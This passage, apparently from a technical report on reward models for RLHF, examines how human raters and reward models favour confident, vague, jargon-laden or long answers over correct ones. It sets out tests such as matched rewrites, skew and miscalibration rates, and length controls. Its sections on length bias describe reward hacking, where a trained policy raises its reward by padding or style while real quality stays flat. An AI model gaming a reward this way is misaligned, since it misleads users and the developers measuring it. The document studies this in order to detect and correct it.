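|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which according to the researchers had the most. A developer who chose a tone by the crowd's marks would have picked the least accurate one.

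The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers knew what they were testing, and the instructions changed more than tone. For example, cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Their shorter length may explain why they contained fewer errors, but it doesn't explain why the crowd thought they contained more.

In this study, technical language did not hide errors from the crowd as a confident tone did. The crowd found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in technical language, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers themselves found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, so the technical answers were somewhat more accurate.

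Factual errors also had little effect on people's overall judgments. A separate group scored answers from several models from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. One reason may be that refusals are easier to spot. Agreement between raters was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 means perfect agreement.

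### Real mechanisms and irrelevant brain science

Psychologists have studied whether people can tell a real explanation from something that sounds like one. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also included brain science that was irrelevant to the logic.

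One item was about the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact you know. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant addition was that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

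Novices, neuroscience students and experts all preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience also raised the novices' and students' ratings, especially of bad explanations.

Adding brain science had also made the explanations longer, so here too people may have been rewarding length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, varied the two separately. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience added 0.23 points and extra length added 0.22, each about a third as much. A bad explanation with both would therefore make up more than half of the gap with a good explanation that had neither.

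Another experiment in that paper is closer to preference data, because people chose between a good explanation and a bad one. They usually chose the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned the brain. A third experiment found that a plain reference to the brain worked as well as technical terms, so a filter for difficult words would miss this kind of false explanation in preference data.

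The effect extends beyond neuroscience. Ammerman's *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science* describes 2016 research by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, which found that people prefer explanations that bring in a more basic science, even when it adds nothing to their understanding. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people like an explanation better when it also gives the phenomenon a label that explains nothing.

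Researchers disagree somewhat about how general these effects are. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) found that people were persuaded by neuroscience when it supported what they already believed and rejected the same study when it didn't. The 2015 paper objects that this study had no version without neuroscience for comparison. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople.

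That figure comes from *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), which also reports two new studies. In the first, 887 students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, the reverse of the usual effect. The second study used all 18 findings from the original research, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise. Ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. Checking whether raters reward mechanisms therefore requires many topics, because one or two could give the wrong answer.

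Participants in these experiments judged short explanations of psychology, not chatbot answers. Still, the results make it plausible that naming a pathway in the kidney would win an answer some votes even if it explained nothing. They are also encouraging, because laypeople in nearly every study preferred the real explanation when nothing else interfered.

### Expert raters and what a crowd cannot check

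Hiring experts to compare answers probably helps avoid rewarding irrelevant detail. In the 2008 research, mentioning the brain did not raise the 48 neuroscience experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. Väth and colleagues also found that irrelevant neuroscience appealed less to people with more expertise.

It is less clear whether experts are better at recognizing a real explanation. In a 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues, experts rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. But Väth and colleagues found that the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations did not grow significantly with expertise, and some of their experts gave a restatement 2 or 3 points out of 3. Only 84 of their 430 participants had a doctorate or a more senior post in neuroscience or a related field, and each participant rated at most four explanations, so the study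 could easily have missed an improvement.

Experts are most useful for judgments that depend on knowledge the answer doesn't supply. Almost anyone can see whether an answer is a refusal, is off topic or repeats itself, and with some training people can probably learn to spot a circular explanation. But nothing in the wording of the confidently wrong answer about lisinopril shows that it is wrong. Raters would have to look up its claims, and they have little time. Hosking and colleagues paid workers 60 pence to check two answers for seven kinds of error, and the typical worker earned over £13 an hour, so each pair took less than three minutes.

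A missing warning is even harder to notice than a false claim. Someone who doesn't know that diuretics make the combination riskier has no reason to mark down an answer that doesn't mention them, and may even prefer it because it is shorter and more reassuring.

Adding more lay raters won't necessarily solve this. If each of five raters has a 20% chance of spotting an error, there is a 67% chance that at least one will spot it, but only a 6% chance that a majority will. Majority voting works well when most raters are right and a few are careless, but it discards the judgment of the one rater who looked something up. Hosking and colleagues took the most common mark from their crowd, so voting may account for some of the errors the crowd missed. For factual errors, it makes more sense to have raters flag the problem and cite a source, then send every flagged answer to someone who can settle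 it.

The order of the questions also affects the scores. In the same study, people who checked for specific errors first gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Asking raters to look for a false claim or an empty explanation before they choose is an easy change, though it can't help them catch errors they don't know enough to recognize.

A developer can measure how much raters miss by deleting the warning about diuretics from a good answer and asking them to choose between the two versions. A specialist should nearly always choose the complete one. If lay raters choose the shorter version half the time, a reward model can't learn from their labels on such questions that the warning matters.

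## Testing whether the reward model prefers specific answers and real mechanisms

As in the robot tasks, a reward model can be accurate on held-out comparisons and still reward the wrong feature. A developer can learn more by changing one feature of an answer, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two scores. Scoring takes little time or compute, so most of the work is writing good pairs.

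### Building a matched pair

Comparing the average scores of existing specific and vague answers would not separate the effect of specificity from the effects of length and writing quality. The human comparisons have the same problem.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead use a language model that is told to rewrite each answer, changing only one feature. The model often corrects spelling or tidies formatting too, so the researchers have it rewrite each answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compare the two rewritten versions.

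They tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, which is whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They put typos into the reviews that did and had GPT-4o do the rewriting. One review got these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The typos in the original lowered its score by 2 points, and GPT-4o corrected them in the first rewrite without being asked. Comparing the original with that rewrite therefore makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0. Across all the reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

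To test for specificity, a developer would:

1. Start with an ordinary answer.
2. Have a language model make it vague.
3. Have the same model make the vague version specific again.
4. Score the versions from steps 2 and 3.

Both versions now contain accidental changes made by the rewriter. The effects of these changes on the score cancel out on average if the rewriter makes the same ones in both directions and they add the same amount to the score whether the answer is vague or specific. Correcting typos meets the first condition, since GPT-4o does it whatever else it is asked to change.

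The correction also mattered when Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models. Simple averages made the complexity of an answer look much more important than the double rewrites did. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

### Skew and miscalibration

A reward model's preference for vague answers is a problem only if people don't share it, so the developer also collects human judgments on the same pairs. Suppose that 100 pairs, each with a vague and a specific version, come out like this:

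| | People prefer vague | People prefer specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers vague | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Reward model prefers specific | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the answer with the suspect feature, here (20 + 50) / 100 = 70%. The human skew is the same share for people, (20 + 5) / 100 = 25%. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree, (50 + 5) / 100 = 55%.

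A developer needs both the skew and the miscalibration rate because the reward model and the people can have the same skew but disagree on individual pairs. If each chose the vague answer in half of the pairs, but never in the same ones, both skews would be 50% and the miscalibration rate would be 100%.

A model that picked 70 vague answers at random would disagree with these people about 60% of the time (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25). The reward model disagreed 55% of the time, which is barely better, so we can learn almost nothing from its choices about which specific answers people liked.

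With only 100 pairs, these figures are rough. The 95% intervals are about 61% to 79% for the reward model's skew, 17% to 33% for the human skew and 45% to 65% for miscalibration. The gap of 45 percentage points between the two skews has an interval of about 33 to 57, so in this example the reward model clearly favors vague answers more often than people do. Detecting a smaller gap would take more pairs. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, each interval would be about a third as wide.

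### What seven models preferred

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this test on four open reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three human votes on each pair.

On average, the reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. If a single model chose the vague answer in 61 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval would be about 51% to 71%. The evidence that the models disagree with people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they strongly prefer vague answers. The AI judges also disagreed with people most on vagueness and length.

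The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, but they showed no overall preference for jargon. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. A model that chose it at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs. Training on such a reward would do little overall to make a policy add or remove jargon, even though people clearly disliked it.

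A high skew can be harmless, as it was for structure. The reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, and miscalibration was only about 15%.

The researchers also calculated the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the amount of each feature in an answer and whether that answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, it was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The reward model therefore tended to choose answers with more of these features, while people tended slightly to choose answers with less of them.

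The training data may be part of the explanation. All four reward models learned from a public collection called Skywork, so their results are not fully independent. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one answer was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure is close to an even split. If 500 of the comparisons differed in jargon, for example, its 95% interval would run from 50% to 59%.

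This explanation works less well for vagueness. People's preference about vagueness was about the same in the training data as in the test pairs, where they liked vague answers much less than the reward models did. Something other than a simple imbalance in the labels probably contributed.

These reward models are no longer new, but the general problem remains. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases toward length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found a bias toward the styles of particular models.

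### What else differed between the vague and specific answers

The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, rather than using crowdworkers, because the questions needed expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about and could probably tell easily which answer was meant to be vague, so their high agreement may reflect expertise, shared expectations or both. Experts who don't know the purpose of the test would give more convincing judgments.

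The questions also covered only research on language processing. People had written 78 of them, and the researchers generated 22 similar ones. Reward models might behave differently on questions about medicine or cooking.

A bigger problem is that the vague answers also covered more topics. GPT-4o's instructions were to make an answer sound comprehensive by "briefly touching upon a wider range of related aspects". To reverse this, GPT-4o had to pick the most relevant aspect and explain it in more depth at roughly the same length. A reward model that rewarded broad coverage would therefore have scored the vague answers higher even if it didn't reward vagueness.

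Rewriting twice can't correct for the accidental change in topics, because that change depended on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o added topics when it made an answer vague and removed them when it made the answer specific.

Formatting may also have mattered. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one covers eight labeled topics, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". Reward models that choose structured answers 89.5% of the time might prefer the vague answer for its layout alone.

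The specific answers could also contain more mistakes. GPT-4o wrote them from the vague versions, which no longer had the original details, so it had to supply new ones from its training. If some were wrong, it would have been reasonable for a reward model to score the vague answer higher.

The length pairs have a similar flaw, as the added details in the exercise example showed. Researchers would want to remove such details when studying length and test them separately when studying specificity.

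A cleaner pair would keep the topics, length, layout, tone and truth of the two answers the same. It is easiest to write the specific version first, check it against a source and then weaken its claims. The weaker claims will also be true, because anything that causes kidney failure also causes a kidney problem. For the lisinopril question, one sentence might become:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
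| Specific | The combination can cause sudden kidney failure, mainly in people who take a diuretic. |
| Vague | The combination can cause certain kidney problems, mainly in people who have other risks. |

Both sentences have 14 words and cover the same subject, but users can tell whether they are at risk only from the specific one. A second set of pairs could vary the number of topics while keeping the answers equally specific. If a reward model scored the vague version higher in 30% of the first set and the broader version higher in 75% of the second, the model that appeared to reward vagueness would actually be rewarding breadth.

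### How a model can like both vagueness and false precision

An earlier paper, *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), found what looks like the opposite problem. It studied cases in which AI judges chose a wrong answer over a right one. One recurring cause was "concreteness bias", which is giving too much credit to answers with figures, citations of authorities or complex terminology.

The test used 14 pairs, each with a good answer and a bad answer that looked more concrete. Among the AI judges, PandaLM, a model trained for judging, was right only 14.3% of the time, compared with 60.7% for GPT-3.5 and 92.9% for GPT-4o. Two of the four existing reward models got every pair right, while the others scored 71.4% and 57.1%. Fourteen pairs are too few to show that even the two perfect scorers reliably prefer the good answer, since a model that failed on almost one in five such pairs would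 still have about a 5% chance of getting all 14 right.

The two problems are compatible. Consider an imaginary reward model that gives one point for each topic an answer mentions and one for each figure or citation, but doesn't check whether any of them are true or useful:

| Answer | Topics | Figures and citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and correct | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Vague | 6 | 0 | 6 |
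| Falsely precise | 2 | 3 (invented) | 5 |

The reward model scores the correct answer below both of the others. A developer who tested only for vagueness might conclude that the model penalizes detail, while one who tested only for false precision might conclude that it rewards detail too much.

Training a reward model to reject answers that only look concrete can also make it favor vague ones. To counter the biases they found, Park and colleagues built OffsetBias, a training set of 8,504 pairs in which the bad answer has an appealing style but contains a serious error. They warn that such a set "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction". The Skywork data includes pairs from OffsetBias, so the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on examples in which the more concrete-looking answer was wrong. This may have pushed them toward vague answers, but none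 of the experiments above tested that.

### Adding and removing a named behavior

Matched pairs test only the features a developer thinks of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest what a reward model is rewarding, then tests each suggestion by editing the answers.

The method starts with two answers to the same question, one with a higher score than the other. The explainer describes a behavior that is more obvious in the higher-scoring answer, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". Another model adds that behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the reward model rewards the behavior, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score.

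In one example, someone asks why cattle can fly. One answer begins by saying that cattle are mammals and never clearly rejects the premise. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. In a better answer, moving the denial from the beginning to the end lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8. Preferring an early denial seems sensible, because the user then learns right away that the premise is false.

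He et al. call these behaviors "mechanisms", meaning anything in an answer that affects its score, such as a friendly tone, rather than a causal explanation.

The explainer learns from the results of these edits, which makes its suggestions more accurate. Even so, only 38% to 48% passed in both directions, depending on the models. The test counts any change in the right direction, however small. An edit that moved each score up or down at random would pass in both directions about a quarter of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence, and the size of the change matters too.

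The reward model RM-Mistral-7B seems to reward both concrete detail and breadth. The researchers combined suggestions from 100 pairs of answers into 15 general preferences for this model, including grounding claims in concrete examples and evidence, and expanding beyond the question into background and broader implications. RM-Mistral-7B was also one of the two models that got all 14 concreteness pairs right, so its preference for concrete detail didn't outweigh the errors in those answers.

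A separate search for preferences that conflicted with human choices found "scope broadening", in which an answer adds related topics nobody asked about, and "polished prestige style", which uses formal or technical wording to make similar content seem more expert. These resemble the vagueness and jargon in the earlier study, but the two studies are not fully independent. He and colleagues trained their explainer partly on the pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, and 7 of the 100 pairs behind the general preferences came from the same source.

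The method is also limited because its instructions forbid the editing model to add new facts, reasoning or examples. This helps to isolate style, but the model can't make a vague answer specific without new facts or add a causal explanation to a bare conclusion without new reasoning. The method is therefore better suited to finding surface proxies for specificity and causal explanation than to measuring those qualities.

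### What the standard benchmarks test

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Two well-known benchmarks test whether the model can recognize a correct answer, not whether it prefers specific answers and real mechanisms.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct answers with wrong ones in chat, code, mathematics and safety. In the chat part, the wrong answer has a factual error that the researchers inserted and human checkers confirmed. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons for each question. In "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones the styles match, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

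Their example is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. A correct answer, that the experiment illustrates superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

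The same thing happens on a larger scale. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model in the usual way on a recent preference dataset. It was right in 91.3% of the easy comparisons, 74.4% of the normal ones and 41.3% of the hard ones, where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Guessing would give 50%, so the model picked the wrong answer in most of the hard comparisons.

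This is good evidence that presentation can outweigh correctness, but the answers differ in content as well as style. The short chat answers in RM-Bench average about 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed ones at least 350, so a detailed answer with one inserted error may still contain many true and useful details that the short one lacks. And since one answer in every pair is wrong, the benchmark can't test which of two correct answers a model would prefer.

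*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four in five areas: factual accuracy, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and staying on topic. The safety questions test whether it can judge when an AI should comply with a request and when it should refuse. A reward model could do well on them without being able to tell a useful warning from a generic one.

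A sixth area, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap in score between correct and wrong answers should also be bigger than the gaps among correct ones, so that a policy isn't strongly rewarded for saying "red" rather than "green".

None of RewardBench 2's six areas tests whether an explanation gives a real cause. A reward model can also score well and still have the problems described above. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 75.3% on the benchmark, but it is one of the four reward models whose choices on vagueness and jargon matched people's poorly.

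### How to test for a real mechanism

To test whether a reward model prefers real explanations, a developer could keep the conclusion the same and change only the reasons for it. Each of the following explanations would end with the same true sentence, "So taking them together can harm the kidneys."

| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Real chain | Ibuprofen stops the vessels into the kidney's filters from widening. Lisinopril stops the vessels out of them from narrowing. With both effects, the pressure that drives filtering can fall. |
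| Scrambled chain | Ibuprofen stops the vessels into the kidney's filters from narrowing. Lisinopril stops the vessels out of them from widening. With both effects, the pressure that drives filtering can fall. |
| Jargon | Ibuprofen modulates renal hemodynamics through cyclooxygenase-dependent pathways. Lisinopril modulates the renin-angiotensin-aldosterone axis through inhibition of angiotensin-converting enzyme. Concurrent modulation of both systems has implications for glomerular function and homeostasis. |
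| Padding | Many people take ibuprofen for pain, and many take lisinopril for blood pressure. People often ask whether they can take the two medicines together, and the answer is useful. |
| Bare conclusion | None |

The first four explanations have 29 words each, so length can't explain a preference among them. The real and scrambled chains also contain the same words, but the scrambled chain swaps "widening" and "narrowing". A reader who follows the steps can see that this breaks the explanation, because blood would then flow in easily and leave with difficulty, and the pressure would tend to rise.

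The pattern of results would show what the reward model responds to:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The real chain beats the scrambled one | The model follows the steps or knows the facts |
| The two chains tie, and both beat the padding | The model rewards anything that looks like an explanation |
| The jargon beats the real chain | The model rewards technical vocabulary |
| The padding beats the bare conclusion | The model rewards length |

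The conclusion is true in every version, but the scrambled chain contains false claims. A reward model that had memorized how ibuprofen works could reject the scrambled chain without following the logic. To distinguish memorization from following the logic, the developer could include questions about an invented machine and describe its parts in the question. Memorized facts wouldn't help with these questions, so a model that still preferred the valid chain would have to be using the description.

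Another test is to keep the explanation and change the question. If the user asks about acetaminophen instead, the explanation of ibuprofen no longer answers the question, and its score should drop sharply.

The test could also use the idea behind the Ties questions. A correct explanation in plain words and the same explanation in correct technical terms should get similar scores, both well above the scrambled chain. Without this check, a reward model that had learned to penalize every technical term could look like an improvement.

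As with the psychology explanations, the test needs many topics. With 400, the 95% interval for a win rate would extend at most about 5 percentage points either way. Human votes matter less here than in the vagueness test because a valid chain is better than a scrambled one, whatever a hurried rater prefers. It would still be worth showing raters the pairs to check whether a reward model could learn the difference from their labels.

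No published study seems to include this set of comparisons for reward models trained on human preferences. The closest is probably *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tests reward models that score solutions to math problems. These models learned from labels marking work as correct or incorrect rather than from people's preferences.

The researchers removed or changed parts of the question and the solution, then measured how much the reward model's score changed. Removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer generally changed the scores most, and removing the question changed them least. The reward models could choose between solutions fairly well without seeing the question. A math model that answered once per problem was right 64.4% of the time on average. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, this rose to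 66.5%, and it was still 66.1% when the reward model couldn't see the question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent rather than whether its reasoning is causally correct, but the results only partly support this. A written solution often repeats the important parts of the question, so a model may not need to see the question itself. Changing the numbers in the question moved the scores a lot, which suggests that the models compare the question with the solution when given both. The experiments show that the presence of steps matters to these models, but don't test valid steps against invalid ones that look equally good.

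A developer could easily scramble explanations on a large scale. *CRoS* (2026) splits a model's reasoning into lines, shuffles them at random and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. It uses this drop as a reward for training a model to reason, but a developer could instead run the shuffled texts through a preference reward model and compare their scores with those of the originals. Shuffling is a cruder test than swapping two words, because a reward model might score the shuffled text lower just for reading badly.

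One example from He and colleagues suggests that the test is worth running. The problem was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer worked through numbered steps, made a mistake in the first and arrived at v = 24. The other gave only "v = 4" and a stated confidence of 95%. RM-Mistral-7B scored the worked answer 4.8 and the short one 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the worked answer lowered its score by 3.6 points. This shows that a reward model can score an answer much higher for including incorrect steps, but since both final answers were wrong, it doesn't show that the model would score bad reasoning above good.

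## Testing for length

A reward model that prefers long answers may be rewarding quality or only length, because detail and explanation take words. Length is also the best-documented surface proxy for quality. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as its most common form.

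### How much of the early gains came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, and Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one worse.

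The researchers grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared each group's average reward before and after training. If training only made answers longer, they would move into higher-scoring groups, but each group's average would stay the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
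| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Almost the whole gain on WebGPT came from longer answers. This estimate is rough, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. But when the researchers used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the answers shorter, length still accounted for all but 15.1% of the gain.

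For the last row, a formula replaced the reward model. It gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens, and ignored what the answers said, yet it did about as well as the trained reward model.

The judges were AI models that imitate human raters, and they may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers than training on the formula, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. If so, a reward for length alone can produce some real detail, and a higher win rate is weak evidence that a reward model measures quality.

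The reward models also exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in the data. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. Most comparisons were hard for the reward model to learn. When it predicted a winner confidently, it usually picked the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

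### Newer reward models can penalize length

Several leading reward models now have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues had a language model solve school math problems 100 times each, then took one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model rewrote the correct solution to be much longer, at 477 words on average. Five reward models then compared each correct version with the wrong solution:

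| Reward model | Prefers the concise correct answer to the wrong one | Prefers the verbose correct answer to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the two had similar lengths. It appeared much more accurate when the correct answer was the long one, but only because it gave longer answers higher scores. The experiment had no long wrong answers, which DeBERTa would probably have scored higher too.

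When the correct answer was verbose, the four newer models still usually chose it, but they chose the shorter wrong answer on 29% to 44% of the problems. The extra words changed the AllenAI model's choice from right to wrong on at least a quarter of the problems.

Some penalty may be justified, because the instructions asked for more explanation and context, which a user might not want, and the rewriting could have introduced mistakes. Fein and colleagues argue only that verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer beat a right one, not that a reward should ignore length.

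They point to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Such curation could go too far. Suppose the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons. Adding 200 in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one would make longer and shorter answers win equally often. With 400 added instead, the longer answer would win only 43% of the time, so a model could do better than chance by always choosing the shorter one. Data that is balanced overall can still be imbalanced on one subject, such as math.

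An experiment in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that changing the data can reverse the bias. The researchers weighted each training pair based only on length and tested the resulting reward model on RM-Bench. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, and rose from 42.0% to 72.0% when the wrong answer did. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2 also fell, from 74.0% to 64.6%. This was a single run, included as a crude alternative to the researchers' own method, which had a smaller effect in both directions.

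The older bias toward length also persists. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' clicks on suggested image edits. Given ten suggestions and a padded version of each that asked for the same edits, the model preferred the padded version every time. Developers therefore can't assume they know whether a new reward model favors longer or shorter text.

### Correlations across prompts and within a prompt

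A common check is to calculate the correlation between the length of answers and their scores. A pooled correlation puts the answers to all prompts together. A within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt, and the developer then averages the results. The two can disagree completely, as in this made-up example:

| | Shortest answer | Middle answer | Longest answer | Correlation |
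|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 100 words, score 4 | 200 words, score 7 | 300 words, score 10 | 1 |
| Hard question | 300 words, score 0 | 400 words, score 3 | 500 words, score 6 | 1 |
| All six answers | | | | 0 |

For either question, another 100 words adds 3 points. But the hard question has longer answers and lower scores, so pooling the two questions exactly cancels this effect.

The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training, because the policy can change its answer but not the question. It is also the one that matters for best-of-N, which draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the example, best-of-N would choose the longest answer to each question. Adding 4 points to the score of every answer to the hard question would not change that choice or the best policy, but it would raise the pooled correlation from 0 to 0.63.

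Real reward models give some prompts higher scores than others. *Poolwise* (2026) found that the text of a prompt alone predicted 7% to 31% of the variation in prompts' average scores, depending on the reward model.

Fein and colleagues show how this can mislead developers. They applied a published length correction to their five reward models, and the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and in three of the models the correlation changed from positive to negative. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would miss this and think the correction had worked.

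*PIKA* (2025) concludes, partly from a pooled correlation of 0.31, that length was not the main factor in its reward model's choices. The paper also reports that the model picked the longest of five answers for 30.8% of prompts, well above the 20% expected by chance, so length or something correlated with it did affect the choices. This figure doesn't show whether the longer answers were better.

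Averages can also hide differences between kinds of prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which studied sycophancy rather than reward, found an overall correlation of 0.18 between the length of Gemini models' answers and the sycophancy ratings AI judges gave them. The correlation was 0.55 for prompts that appealed to authority and −0.16 for prompts that invited flattery.

A correlation also misses curved relationships between length and score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and sometimes dipped. A curve may explain why the AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation on math problems was close to zero (0.03), although the model strongly penalized the verbose rewrites. Ordinary answers to the same problem probably differ much less in length than an answer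 and its verbose rewrite, which was almost three times as long. A developer should therefore test rewrites of several lengths as well as ordinary answers.

### Length-controlled win rates

The win rates of trained models have a similar problem, since AI judges may prefer a model just because it writes more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the model it competes against. They fit a regression to the judge's choices on 805 prompts:

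log-odds of winning = difference between the models + effect of length + difficulty of the prompt

They then set the effect of length to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if the difference between the models contributes 0.2, length contributes 0.6 and difficulty contributes nothing, the ordinary win rate is 69% and the length-controlled one is 55%.

Controlling for length makes the score harder to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The score's correlation with human votes on Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

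The method assumes that any advantage from length is undeserved. If a model wins on some prompts because its longer answers contain more useful information, the regression may count that advantage as an effect of length and remove it. A developer could also unfairly raise a model's score by cutting off its worst answers, because the regression would attribute their low quality to their length. Dubois and colleagues adjusted the regression to prevent this.

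It also assumes that the effect of length follows the same curve on every prompt. Fein and colleagues point out that this may not hold for new prompts, or when a reward model chooses among many answers to one prompt. If one model's answers are nearly always much longer, there are few comparisons between answers of equal length, so the result depends heavily on the regression formula.

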